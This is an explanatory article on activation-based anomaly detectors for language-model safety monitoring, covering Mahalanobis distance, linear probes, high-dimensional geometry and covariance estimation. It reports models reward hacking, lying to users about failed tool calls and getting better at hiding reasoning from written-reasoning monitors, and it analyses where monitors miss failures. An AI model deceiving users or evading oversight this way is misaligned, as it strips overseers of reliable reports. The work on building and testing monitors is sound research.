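# Anomaly detection on model activations: what high-dimensional geometry allows and prevents

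## What an activation monitor does and how it is judged

An activation monitor reads a neural network's internal numbers while the network runs, turns them into a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many such monitors use anomaly detection, a branch of statistics that identifies observations unlike the normal ones. Banks apply it to card payments and factories to vibrating machinery, where an observation may consist of a dozen measurements. In a large language model, an observation consists of thousands, and distance, density and sample size behave differently at that scale than in two or three dimensions.

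### What the numbers are

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and describe it as a channel that the layers share. Some layers also copy information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the last word of a question can carry information about the whole question. An activation is the vector that the network computes inside one layer for one token.

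*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for each token. The 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 coordinates, so it produces about two million.

A single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The information lies in directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates, and a monitor has to find the directions that matter.

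### Why read them at all

One reason to monitor activations is that it adds little computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. A simple detector on a 4,096-coordinate vector needs about 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion to process one token. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds that such a monitor can act before the model completes a harmful step.

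The other reason is that the visible text may not show the problem. Developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reading the other's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute's tests indicate that several properties that this monitoring relies on are weakening. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar view in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models that predict text better also get better at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what their written reasoning shows. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that detectors on activations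 caught cases of reward hacking (earning the reward for a task by cheating) that monitors of written reasoning had missed.

Researchers disagree about how much the activations add. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original run, and others used a rerun in which the researchers had paraphrased the transcript, changed its format or added a system prompt. Monitors using the original run scored higher in every comparison, but by no more than 0.014 over the best rerun on AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rerunning the model on the transcript therefore recovered most of what those monitors needed.

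Theory supports the same conclusion. A network's activations follow from its input and its weights, so, as Gao notes, an observer with the complete input and unlimited computing power could work out everything they contain. Activations are useful because they put information in a convenient form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

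### Unusual inputs and harmful acts

Builders design activation monitors to detect three different things. One is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is unlike the data the builder used to fit the detector or the data the developer used to train the model. It may be a new kind of attack, or just a language missing from that data.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, created something similar but milder by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of personal names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. Names are ordinary in prompts, so a detector has to pick up a difference in how the model processes them. Anomaly detection, as Johnston and colleagues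 use it, makes no assumption about where the odd behaviour comes from, whereas searches for backdoors usually assume a rare codeword or pattern in the input.

In deception, the model gives a false account of the facts or of what it has done. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which an assistant tries to add an item to a to-do list, gets an error, and tells the user that the item is there. The request is ordinary and the reply reads like an honest one, but it contradicts the error.

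These cases show that unusualness and harm can each occur without the other. Feng and colleagues tested both situations by combining a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe, with a detector that scores how far a conversation's activations lie from those of familiar safe conversations. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The combination then flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that the researchers had machine-translated into Swahili, but only 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant lied about missing or failed tools and 1.8% of those in which it wrote insecure code.

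The activation detector caused the Swahili alarms, since the guard model alone raised none. But adding the detector also increased average detection from 38.8% to 44.8% across seven kinds of misconduct absent from the training data. What such a detector treats as unusual depends heavily on the examples of normal use its builder gives it. When the researchers added twenty Swahili conversations to those examples, the Swahili alarm rate fell to 7.6%.

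### Three families of detector

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the average of normal activations, with each direction divided by its normal spread. For an activation x, a normal mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, and tend to rise and fall together, with covariance 0.8. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36. The point (2, 2) gives 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.44, so D is about 2.1. The point (2, −2) gives 14.4 / 0.36 = 40, so D is about 6.3. Both points lie 2.83 from the mean by ordinary distance, and neither has a coordinate that is unusual on its own. D is larger for (2, −2) because normal data almost never have one coordinate that far above its mean while the other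 is that far below.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the same quantity as a sum over the data's own axes, where each term is the squared distance along an axis divided by the variance along it. In the example, the normal variance is 1.8 along the rising diagonal and 0.2 along the falling one, so a squared distance of 8 gives 8 / 1.8 = 4.44 along the first and 8 / 0.2 = 40 along the second, as before. A deviation of a given size therefore adds most to the total in the directions where normal data vary least. Whitening rotates and rescales the coordinates so that normal data have unit variance in every direction and no correlations, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance.

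The statistic dates from 1936. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) made it a standard tool for neural networks. For image classifiers, they computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored each new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, their method rejected 90.9% of foreign images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. A language model has no such classes, so Feng and colleagues fitted one mean and one covariance matrix to all their safe conversations. Their distances were typically between 50 and 100, far above the 2.1 and 6.3 in the toy example, because thousands of directions each add to the distance, and the totals cluster around a large value.

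A density-based detector estimates how probable an activation is under normal use and flags the improbable ones. If normal activations follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, the Mahalanobis distance D is enough, because the logarithm of the density equals a constant minus D²/2. The density at (2, −2) is then about 50 million times lower than at (2, 2). But real activations may not be Gaussian. If half the normal activations cluster around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), the mean (0, 0) gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, though no normal activation comes near it. More flexible density scores exist for such cases. Johnston and colleagues tried the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and a normalising flow, a network that transforms the data into a simple distribution whose density is easy to compute. Density scores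 on network features are older than the Mahalanobis version. Lee and colleagues credit Feinman and colleagues with using them against adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of what it should detect. In its simplest, linear form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b.

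Training picks the weights w and the offset b so that the bad examples score high and the normal ones low. Goodfire found its reward-hacking signal with a cruder method, which subtracts the average activation of the normal examples from that of the bad ones and uses the difference as the weights. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study what each layer of an image classifier had computed, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points, because they measure the model without affecting it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers later adapted probes into safety monitors for high-stakes requests and deceptive intent.

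The main practical difference is that a probe needs labelled bad examples for training, and a Mahalanobis or other density-based detector does not. Those labels let a probe separate bad anomalies from harmless ones. Suppose, in the two-dimensional example, that every known failure lies near (2, −2), and that training yields the weights (1, −1) with no offset. The probe gives (2, −2) a score of 4 and its mirror image (−2, 2) a score of −4, although both have a Mahalanobis distance of 6.3. But it also gives (10, 10) a score of 0, the same as the mean, although that point's Mahalanobis distance is 10.5. The probe can therefore miss a failure that lies in a direction missing from the labelled examples.

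### Measuring hits and false alarms

The builder of any detector needs three separate datasets. The builder fits the detector to the reference set, which holds activations from normal use, and chooses the alarm threshold using the calibration set, which holds other normal examples. Using the same examples for both steps would make the detector look better than it is, because it has already been fitted to them. The builder then measures the finished monitor's performance on the test set, which contains both normal and bad cases. Even a detector fitted without bad examples needs them in the test set, because otherwise nobody can know what it catches.

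Take an invented test with 1,000 normal requests and 50 bad ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal requests | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Bad requests | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm, here 10 / 1,000 or 1%. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that trigger one, here 30 / 50 or 60%. A lower threshold raises both, so neither number means much alone, and researchers tend to report recall at a fixed FPR, as Feng and colleagues do at 1%.

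AUROC is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. The test above has 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 such pairs, so if the bad case scores higher in 47,500 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, so it can be a misleading guide to how well a detector's alarms will work.

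All these rates also depend on the alarm unit, which is whether alarms are counted per token, per request or per whole task. The table's rates are per request. If they were per token, a 500-token request would give the monitor 500 chances to raise a false alarm.

### From activations to alarms

To build a monitor, the builder first decides which layers and tokens to record, and whether to average over a request or keep every token. The builder then fits the monitor by estimating the mean and covariance, storing the normal examples, or training the probe. The next step is to score new activations and test the scores on the intended targets, preferably mixed with harmless but unusual inputs like the Swahili conversations. It makes sense to set the threshold only after this test, using the calibration set and a false alarm rate that the people handling the alarms can manage.

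A monitor that passes these steps is fitted to one version of one model. Further training can cause representation drift, a change in where the model places the same content in activation space, and users bring new kinds of requests. The builder has to recheck the detector and its threshold after either change. In a live service, an alarm may stop a task, pass a request to a stronger checker or call in a person. *GateWatch* (2026), which presents a compact probe design, requires a production monitor to be accurate, small, fast and explainable, because a service may run many monitors at once. Its stress test ran 1,000 simultaneously.

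## How distances behave in thousands of dimensions

The Mahalanobis distances that Feng and colleagues measured were typically between 50 and 100. An observation 50 standard deviations from the mean would be extremely unusual in one dimension, but it is ordinary in thousands of dimensions. To see why, suppose the whitened normal activations are Gaussian, with d independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and variance 1. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary length of the whitened vector. Real activations are neither Gaussian nor equally spread in every direction, so the figures that follow apply to real networks only roughly.

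### Normal points lie in a thin shell

The squared length of a whitened activation is a sum of d squares:

D² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d².

Each squared coordinate has mean 1 because the coordinate has variance 1. The square's own variance is 2, because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3 and 3 − 1² = 2. The means and variances of independent terms add up, so D², the sum of these d squares, has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Its distribution is called the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. For d = 4,096, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.5.

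The length is therefore about √4,096 = 64. The slope of the square root at d is 1/(2√d), which is 1/128 here, so the spread of the length is about 90.5 / 128, or 0.7. It is close to 0.7 in any high dimension, because √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that the variance of the length never exceeds 2 and reports a simulation in which 100 random points in 10,000 dimensions had an average length of 100.03, with a variance of about 0.5.

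| Coordinates | Typical length | Spread of length | Typical distance between two points | Spread of the cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 1.8 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 14.1 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.71 | 90.5 | 0.016 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 0.71 | 181 | 0.008 |

This is concentration of measure, the tendency of sums over many coordinates to take nearly the same value for almost every point. With 4,096 coordinates, fewer than one normal activation in 100 million lies within 60 units of the mean. A Gaussian density is highest at the mean, but the number of points in a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and in high dimensions almost all the volume is far from the centre. Shrinking every side of a 4,096-dimensional cube by 0.1% removes 98% of its volume, because 0.999^4096 is about 0.017.

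In the earlier example with two clusters, the mean scored zero although no normal activation was near it. The same is true of a single Gaussian cloud in high dimensions, so a monitor needs a lower threshold as well as an upper one to catch activations close to the mean.

### Distances between points, and angles

If two points are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, each coordinate of their difference has variance 2. Their squared distance therefore averages 2d, and when d is 4,096 the distance is about √8,192 = 90.5. Each vector is about √4,096 = 64 long, and a square with sides of 64 has a diagonal of 90.5, which suggests that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

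Wegner's calculation shows that two independent points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their inner product has mean 0 and variance d, so for d = 4,096 its standard deviation is 64. Dividing by the product of their lengths, about 64 × 64, gives a cosine of about 0 ± 1/64, or an angle of about 90 ± 0.9 degrees. Any direction chosen without reference to the data is likewise almost perpendicular to nearly every normal activation.

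The squared distances from one normal point to 10,000 others vary because the other points differ in length (variance 2d) and in their angle to the first point (variance 4d). For d = 4,096, this gives the distances a standard deviation of 0.87. The extremes of 10,000 Gaussian draws usually lie just under four standard deviations from the average, so the nearest point is about 87 units away and the farthest about 94, only 7% or 8% farther.

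### When the nearest neighbour stops being special

Some detectors compare an activation with its nearest neighbours in the reference set, which only makes sense if those neighbours are distinctly closer than other points. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) gives a general condition under which they are not. The theorem assumes a fixed number of independent data points from one distribution, and a query point chosen independently of them. Its condition concerns the distance from the query to a data point, raised to some fixed power and then divided by the average of that quantity. If the variance of this ratio goes to zero as the dimension grows, the farthest point ends up at nearly the same distance as the nearest: for any margin ε, the probability that the farthest distance is at most 1 + ε times the nearest one approaches 1.

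The whitened Gaussian model meets the condition. Its squared distances have mean 2d and variance 8d, so dividing them by their mean gives a variance of 8d / (2d)² = 2/d, which shrinks to zero as d grows. Distances can also converge without independent coordinates, as in an example from Beyer and colleagues where every coordinate is correlated with all the others.

They also give counterexamples, in which distances do not become nearly equal as dimensions are added. If all the coordinates are copies of one number, the points lie on a line, and adding more copies doesn't change their relative distances. Data with two underlying degrees of freedom also keep their contrast between near and far points, however many coordinates describe them. Neighbours can also remain meaningful when the data form tight, well-separated clusters and the query falls inside one of them. In a simulation with a million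 uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. For the data with two degrees of freedom, this ratio stayed at its two-dimensional level even with 100 coordinates.

*On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) shows that relative contrast falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Relative contrast is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest. The result assumes independent, uniformly distributed coordinates and distances measured from the origin. For Euclidean distance, the gap itself stays about the same size as d increases, while the distances grow.

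Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of their squares. Unlike the Euclidean gap, its gap grows with √d. Its relative contrast still falls as 1/√d, but tends to be higher than that of Euclidean distance in the same number of dimensions. In 1,000 trials with ten random points in 20 dimensions, Manhattan distance gave the higher relative contrast 97.1% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore recommended it over Euclidean distance for high-dimensional data.

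### Irrelevant coordinates do the damage

Anomaly detection can still work when contrast is low, because these results describe how normal points differ from each other, while detection depends on how abnormal points differ from normal ones. If nearly every normal activation has a length between 62 and 66, an activation of length 75 stands out more clearly than it would if normal lengths varied widely.

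In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) treat distance concentration and irrelevant attributes as separate problems, which researchers often group together as the "curse of dimensionality". In a tutorial based on the survey, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), they conclude that concentration is not the main problem. A point that deviates in every coordinate becomes easier to detect as coordinates are added, but if it deviates in only a few, ordinary variation in the others can hide it.

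They illustrated this with 100,000 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions and one outlier, placed two standard deviations from the mean in some coordinates and left ordinary in the others. By the chi-square law, 1% of normal points in 100 dimensions have a squared length above 135.8. An outlier that deviates in two coordinates has an average squared length of about 106, with 8 from those two and about 98 from the rest, so it exceeds that threshold only about 2% of the time. It has to deviate in twelve coordinates to exceed it about half the time. If it deviates in all 100, its squared length is 400, which is above any sensible threshold.

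Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, make the same distinction for data that come from several groups. Two Gaussian groups with widely separated means can become easier to tell apart as the dimension rises, provided that the added coordinates carry information about the groups. Houle and colleagues built artificial datasets with up to 640 dimensions, some with every coordinate relevant and others with only ten relevant. Contrast fell with dimension in both kinds, so a loss of contrast is a poor guide to whether a detector can work. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) also finds that neighbour relations can remain correct even when noise makes up most of each distance.

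Concentration makes thresholds sensitive to small changes in the data. Zimek and colleagues note that scores can rank points well even when they are nearly equal, which makes it hard to set a threshold between normal and abnormal. With 4,096 coordinates, 1% of normal activations have a squared distance above about 4,310, which is only 5% above the average. A harmless 5% rise in the variance of every direction would therefore push about half of normal activations over that threshold.

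### What it takes to detect a shift

The same model shows how large a change has to be before the Mahalanobis distance reveals it. Suppose a failure adds a fixed vector δ to an otherwise normal activation x, measured in whitened units. The squared distance becomes

‖x + δ‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·δ + ‖δ‖².

The middle term averages zero, so the shift raises the score by its squared length, ‖δ‖², on average. Normal variation in ‖x‖² has a standard deviation of √(2d), so detection depends mainly on the ratio of ‖δ‖² to √(2d).

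With d = 4,096, a shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction adds 25 to a score whose standard deviation is normally 90.5. The average score rises from 4,096 to 4,121, still far below the threshold of 4,310 that gives a 1% false-positive rate, so the monitor catches about 2% of such cases.

If the builder knows the direction of the shift, the builder can project each activation onto that direction and ignore the other 4,095 dimensions. The projections of normal activations follow a standard Gaussian, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The shift moves the average projection to 5, so the detector misses a shifted activation only when normal variation lowers its projection by more than 2.67, and it catches 99.6% of shifted activations.

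| Length of the shift | Average rise in D² | Caught by Mahalanobis distance | Caught by a detector aimed at the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.3% | 75% |
| 5 | 25 | 2% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 11% | nearly 100% |
| 14.6 | 213 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 22 | 484 | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

A shift of 14 to 15 raises the average score only to the threshold, so half the cases are still missed. The shift has to be about 22 to match the aimed detector's 99.6%.

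The difference comes entirely from the directions in which nothing has changed. With two coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance would catch the shift of 5 about 98% of the time, and with 100 coordinates about 26%. To remain equally detectable, the squared shift has to grow in proportion to √d. The shift itself therefore grows as the fourth root of d, so 16 times as many coordinates require a shift twice as large. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, state the limiting form of this rule for the chi-square test, which is equivalent to a threshold on D². As the dimension grows, the test becomes powerless if the squared shift divided by √d goes to zero, and its errors vanish if that ratio goes to infinity.

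Manhattan length is no better at detecting a shift along one coordinate, despite its higher contrast. A shift of 5 along one whitened coordinate raises Manhattan length by about 4.2, or 0.11 times its normal spread of 38.6. The same shift raises squared Euclidean length by 25, or 0.28 times its normal spread of 90.5.

The comparison with the aimed detector is somewhat unfair because it assumes the builder knows the direction of the shift, which may not be the case. If the builder's direction is off by 60 degrees, the shift of 5 counts as only 2.5, and recall drops to 57%. A direction chosen at random would typically be within a degree or so of perpendicular to the shift and detect almost nothing. The chi-square test doesn't depend on the shift's direction. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that it has the best worst-case detection of any test when only the total length of the shift is known.

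A middle course is to check every coordinate separately and raise an alarm if any is extreme. The threshold has to be high, because a normal activation with 4,096 coordinates has on average 11 that are more than three standard deviations from the mean. To keep false alarms at 1%, each coordinate needs a threshold of about 4.7 standard deviations. A shift of 5 standard deviations along a single coordinate then triggers an alarm about 61% of the time, much better than 2%. But if the same shift were spread evenly over all the coordinates, each would move by only 0.08 standard deviations, and the check would be almost useless. The check therefore works only if the builder has found a coordinate system in which each failure shows up in only one or a few coordinates.

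The best test also depends on how many coordinates a failure affects. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the chi-square test is essentially optimal when the number of affected coordinates is at least on the order of √d, which is 64 here. Checking only the largest value is optimal when the number is at most about the fourth root of d, or 8. Between 8 and 64, both tests can do badly, and the paper recommends a method called higher criticism, which counts how many coordinates exceed a given level and compares that count with the number expected by chance. These results are for very large d, so 8 and 64 are rough guides.

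### Where many coordinates help

Small changes can become easy to detect when they occur in many coordinates. Suppose a failure moves every one of the 4,096 coordinates by 0.3 standard deviations. A two-sided test on a single coordinate, with a 1% false-positive rate, would catch it 1.3% of the time. Across all the coordinates, the squared shift is 4,096 × 0.09 = 369, about four times the normal variation in D², and a test on the Mahalanobis distance catches 94% of cases.

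The Mahalanobis distance depends only on a shift's total length in whitened space, so a shift of length 5 is equally hard to detect whether it lies along one coordinate or is spread across thousands. A spread-out change becomes easy to detect when each additional coordinate adds to that length.

High dimension also makes it easy to single out one known point. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved that in a large random set, a single flat boundary can usually separate each point from all the others. In one of their examples, 2.7 million points are distributed uniformly in a 100-dimensional ball, and the probability that every point can be separated from the rest this way is above 99%.

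The proof uses both the thin shell and the near-right angles. Suppose the ball has 100 dimensions and a radius of 1, and a flat boundary lies 0.71 from the centre, perpendicular to the line from the centre to a chosen point x. The chance that x lies within 0.71 of the centre is 0.71 to the power of 100, or about one in 10¹⁵. Another random point has an even smaller chance of landing on the far side of the boundary from the centre. Adding up the chances of failure over all pairs of 2.7 million points gives a total below 1%.

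The effect is even stronger in the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian model. A boundary halfway between the mean and a normal point is 32 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance that any one other point crosses it is around 10⁻²²⁴.

Gorban and Tyukin proposed using linear separation in high dimensions to correct an AI system after a mistake. An engineer records the system's internal vector at the moment of the error and adds a linear rule that detects that vector, without changing the system's other behaviour. The engineer can calculate the rule directly, without retraining. In their theorems, the number of points that such rules can separate grows exponentially with the dimension.

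These results are less useful for anomaly detection than they seem. If every point is separable from the rest, normal points are too, so separability is not evidence that something is wrong. A rule that catches one failure also may not catch the next. Gorban and Tyukin expect a single rule to cover only a small set of errors, fewer than the number of coordinates, if the errors' vectors are independent. One rule may cover more if the vectors are positively correlated.

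In this model, generalizing from one example can be hard. Suppose a failure always adds the same shift of 5, and the builder has recorded it once. The recorded vector has a length of about 64, most of it from ordinary variation unrelated to the failure. A detector aimed along that vector separates the recorded case perfectly. But a new instance of the same failure raises the detector's score by only about 25 / 64 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations, so at a 1% false-positive rate it catches fewer than 3% of new instances.

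The theorems also depend on how the data are distributed. According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018), the essential condition is that no region of relatively small volume holds a relatively large share of the probability. Normal activations that cluster tightly, perhaps because thousands of users send nearly identical requests, would violate this condition.

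### How far real activations follow the model

Language-model activations have much more structure than a whitened Gaussian cloud. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) examined them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. For some of the models, whose activations had 4,096 coordinates, the autoencoder had 16,384 features, but an average input activated only about 100 of them. Similar inputs tended to share active features.

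They then compared detectors of unsafe inputs on six models. The Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to safe data, had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did better on every model, as the rule for shifts predicts, with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99.

However, the Gaussian model predicts a much larger gap between the probe and the Mahalanobis distance than Chen and colleagues measured. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the probe scored 0.972. In the Gaussian model, that corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 standard deviations, and the Mahalanobis distance would then score only about 0.52, barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues measured 0.913. One likely reason for the difference is that unsafe inputs do not all shift activations by the same amount in the same direction, so a single probe direction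 captures only part of what makes them unusual. Another is that real activations vary mostly in far fewer than 4,096 directions, which would leave less irrelevant variation to hide a shift.

*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) suggests splitting such data into two parts. The builder first extracts the few directions that hold most of the structure, which may need a nonlinear method. The builder then analyses the rest as a high-dimensional random cloud, where simple linear rules work well. Both parts require estimating, from a limited sample, how normal activations vary in each direction.

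## Estimating normal activations from a limited sample

The shift calculations above assume that the builder knows the mean and covariance of normal activations exactly, but in practice the builder has to estimate both from the reference set. A covariance matrix for d coordinates has d variances and one covariance for each pair of coordinates, or d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. For d = 4,096, that is 8,390,656 entries. Ten thousand reference examples contain about 41 million numbers, or roughly five for each entry.

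### Why inversion makes the errors worse

The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it divides by the variance along each axis. Underestimating a variance by 0.005 raises the weight on that axis from 1 to about 1.005 if the true variance is 1, but doubles it from 100 to 200 if the true variance is 0.01.

A limited sample always produces some variance estimates that are much too low. Suppose normal activations have d dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction, and the builder estimates the covariance from n examples. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, implies that the variances along the estimated axes run from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is 0.64, so the estimates run from 0.13 to 2.69. The low estimates are for directions in which these 10,000 examples happen to vary little. New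 examples vary as much in those directions as in any other, but the detector divides their squared deviations by the estimated variance, which multiplies them by up to 1/0.13, or 7.7. With 4,096 examples or fewer, some estimated variances are exactly zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

### The exact result for a new normal point

For Gaussian data, statisticians know exactly how far a new normal point lies from an estimated mean when an estimated covariance sets the scale. The result comes from Harold Hotelling's T² statistic, and *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on monitoring manufactured products, uses it to set alarm limits:

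D² follows [d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d))] × F(d, n − d).

F(d, n − d) is the F-distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent averages of squared standard Gaussians. The numerator averages d squares and reflects variation in the new point, while the denominator averages n − d squares and reflects error in the estimated covariance. The mean of D² is very nearly d × n / (n − d − 2).

With 10,000 reference examples and 4,096 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new normal activation has a mean of 4,096 × 10,000 / 5,902 = 6,940 and a standard deviation of about 200. The chi-square law, which assumes a known covariance, gives a threshold of about 4,310 for a 1% false-positive rate. That is 13 standard deviations below the mean, so a monitor using it flags practically every normal activation.

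The problem does not show up in the reference examples. Their squared distances average d(n − 1)/n, just under 4,096, whatever distribution the examples come from, because the covariance was estimated from those same examples. For Gaussian data, these distances follow a scaled beta distribution, which *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) uses to find outliers within a fitted dataset. Here that distribution has a standard deviation of about 70, so the threshold of 4,310 flags about 0.1% of the reference examples.

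*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) derives a similar F-distribution rule and says that it differs appreciably from the simpler one only when the training set is small. With thousands of coordinates, though, even a training set of 200,000 examples is small enough for the difference to matter.

| Reference examples | Average D² of new normal points | False alarms at the textbook 1% threshold | Recall for a shift of 14.6, threshold from held-out data |
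|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 22,700 | nearly 100% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 6,940 | nearly 100% | 29% |
| 50,000 | 4,460 | 93% | 46% |
| 200,000 | 4,180 | 9% | 49% |
| Covariance known exactly | 4,096 | 1% | 50% |

The builder can correct the false-positive rate by scoring the calibration set and setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of the set exceeds. With 10,000 reference examples, the threshold is about 7,420. This method needs no formula and works for non-Gaussian data.

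It does not recover the lost recall, as the last column shows. With a covariance estimated from 10,000 examples, a shift of 14.6 adds about 361 to the score instead of 213, but the spread of normal scores grows from 90.5 to 200. Estimating the covariance multiplies the ratio of this increase to the spread by √(1 − d/n), which is 0.77 here. A reference set with ten times as many examples as coordinates would preserve about 95% of the ratio.

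These counts assume independent examples. Tokens from the same conversation resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from 50 conversations carry much less information than 10,000 tokens from 10,000 conversations. The formula gives the same result for any Gaussian distribution with some variance in every direction. Even if real activations vary mostly in a few hundred directions, a builder who inverts the full covariance matrix needs just as many examples.

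### Estimating fewer numbers

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, named after Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, pulls the estimated variances towards their average. It replaces the estimated matrix S with

(1 − α)S + αvI,

where v is the average estimated variance, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. A formula sets α from the data so as to minimise the expected squared error in the matrix. The result always has an inverse, even with fewer examples than coordinates.

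Shrinkage reduces sensitivity in the directions where normal activations vary least. If a direction has variance 0.01, the average variance is 1 and α is 0.1, shrinkage raises the direction's variance to 0.109. A deviation of 0.5, which is five normal standard deviations, then adds 2.3 to the squared distance instead of 25. The formula for α does not prevent this because it minimises errors in the covariance matrix, to which a small variance contributes little, rather than errors in the inverse.

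A diagonal covariance matrix keeps the 4,096 variances and sets every covariance to zero. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate it reasonably well, but a detector that uses it can't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) had squared distances of 4.4 and 40 under the full covariance matrix, but both have a squared distance of 8 under the diagonal one.

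Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the reference set varies most, and the builder can compute the Mahalanobis distance in those alone. If the builder keeps 200 directions, estimating from 10,000 examples inflates the average score of new points by only 2%, compared with 69% for the full matrix. The spread of normal scores falls to about 20, so a shift of 10 that lies entirely within the kept directions adds 100 to the score, five times that spread. A shift in the discarded directions adds nothing, so this remedy depends on whether failures appear where normal activations vary most, and the results of the experiments below conflict on this.

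### When the data are not Gaussian

More data cannot help if the activations do not have the shape the detector assumes. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) fitted the detector to activations from SwinV2-B, an image classifier whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates. They used more than a million images, so sampling error was negligible. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, the detector still missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a test set of objects outside the classifier's 1,000 categories. For a slightly less accurate classifier of another design, the miss rate was only 31.3%. Papers usually call this miss rate "FPR@95" because they count familiar images as the positive cases.

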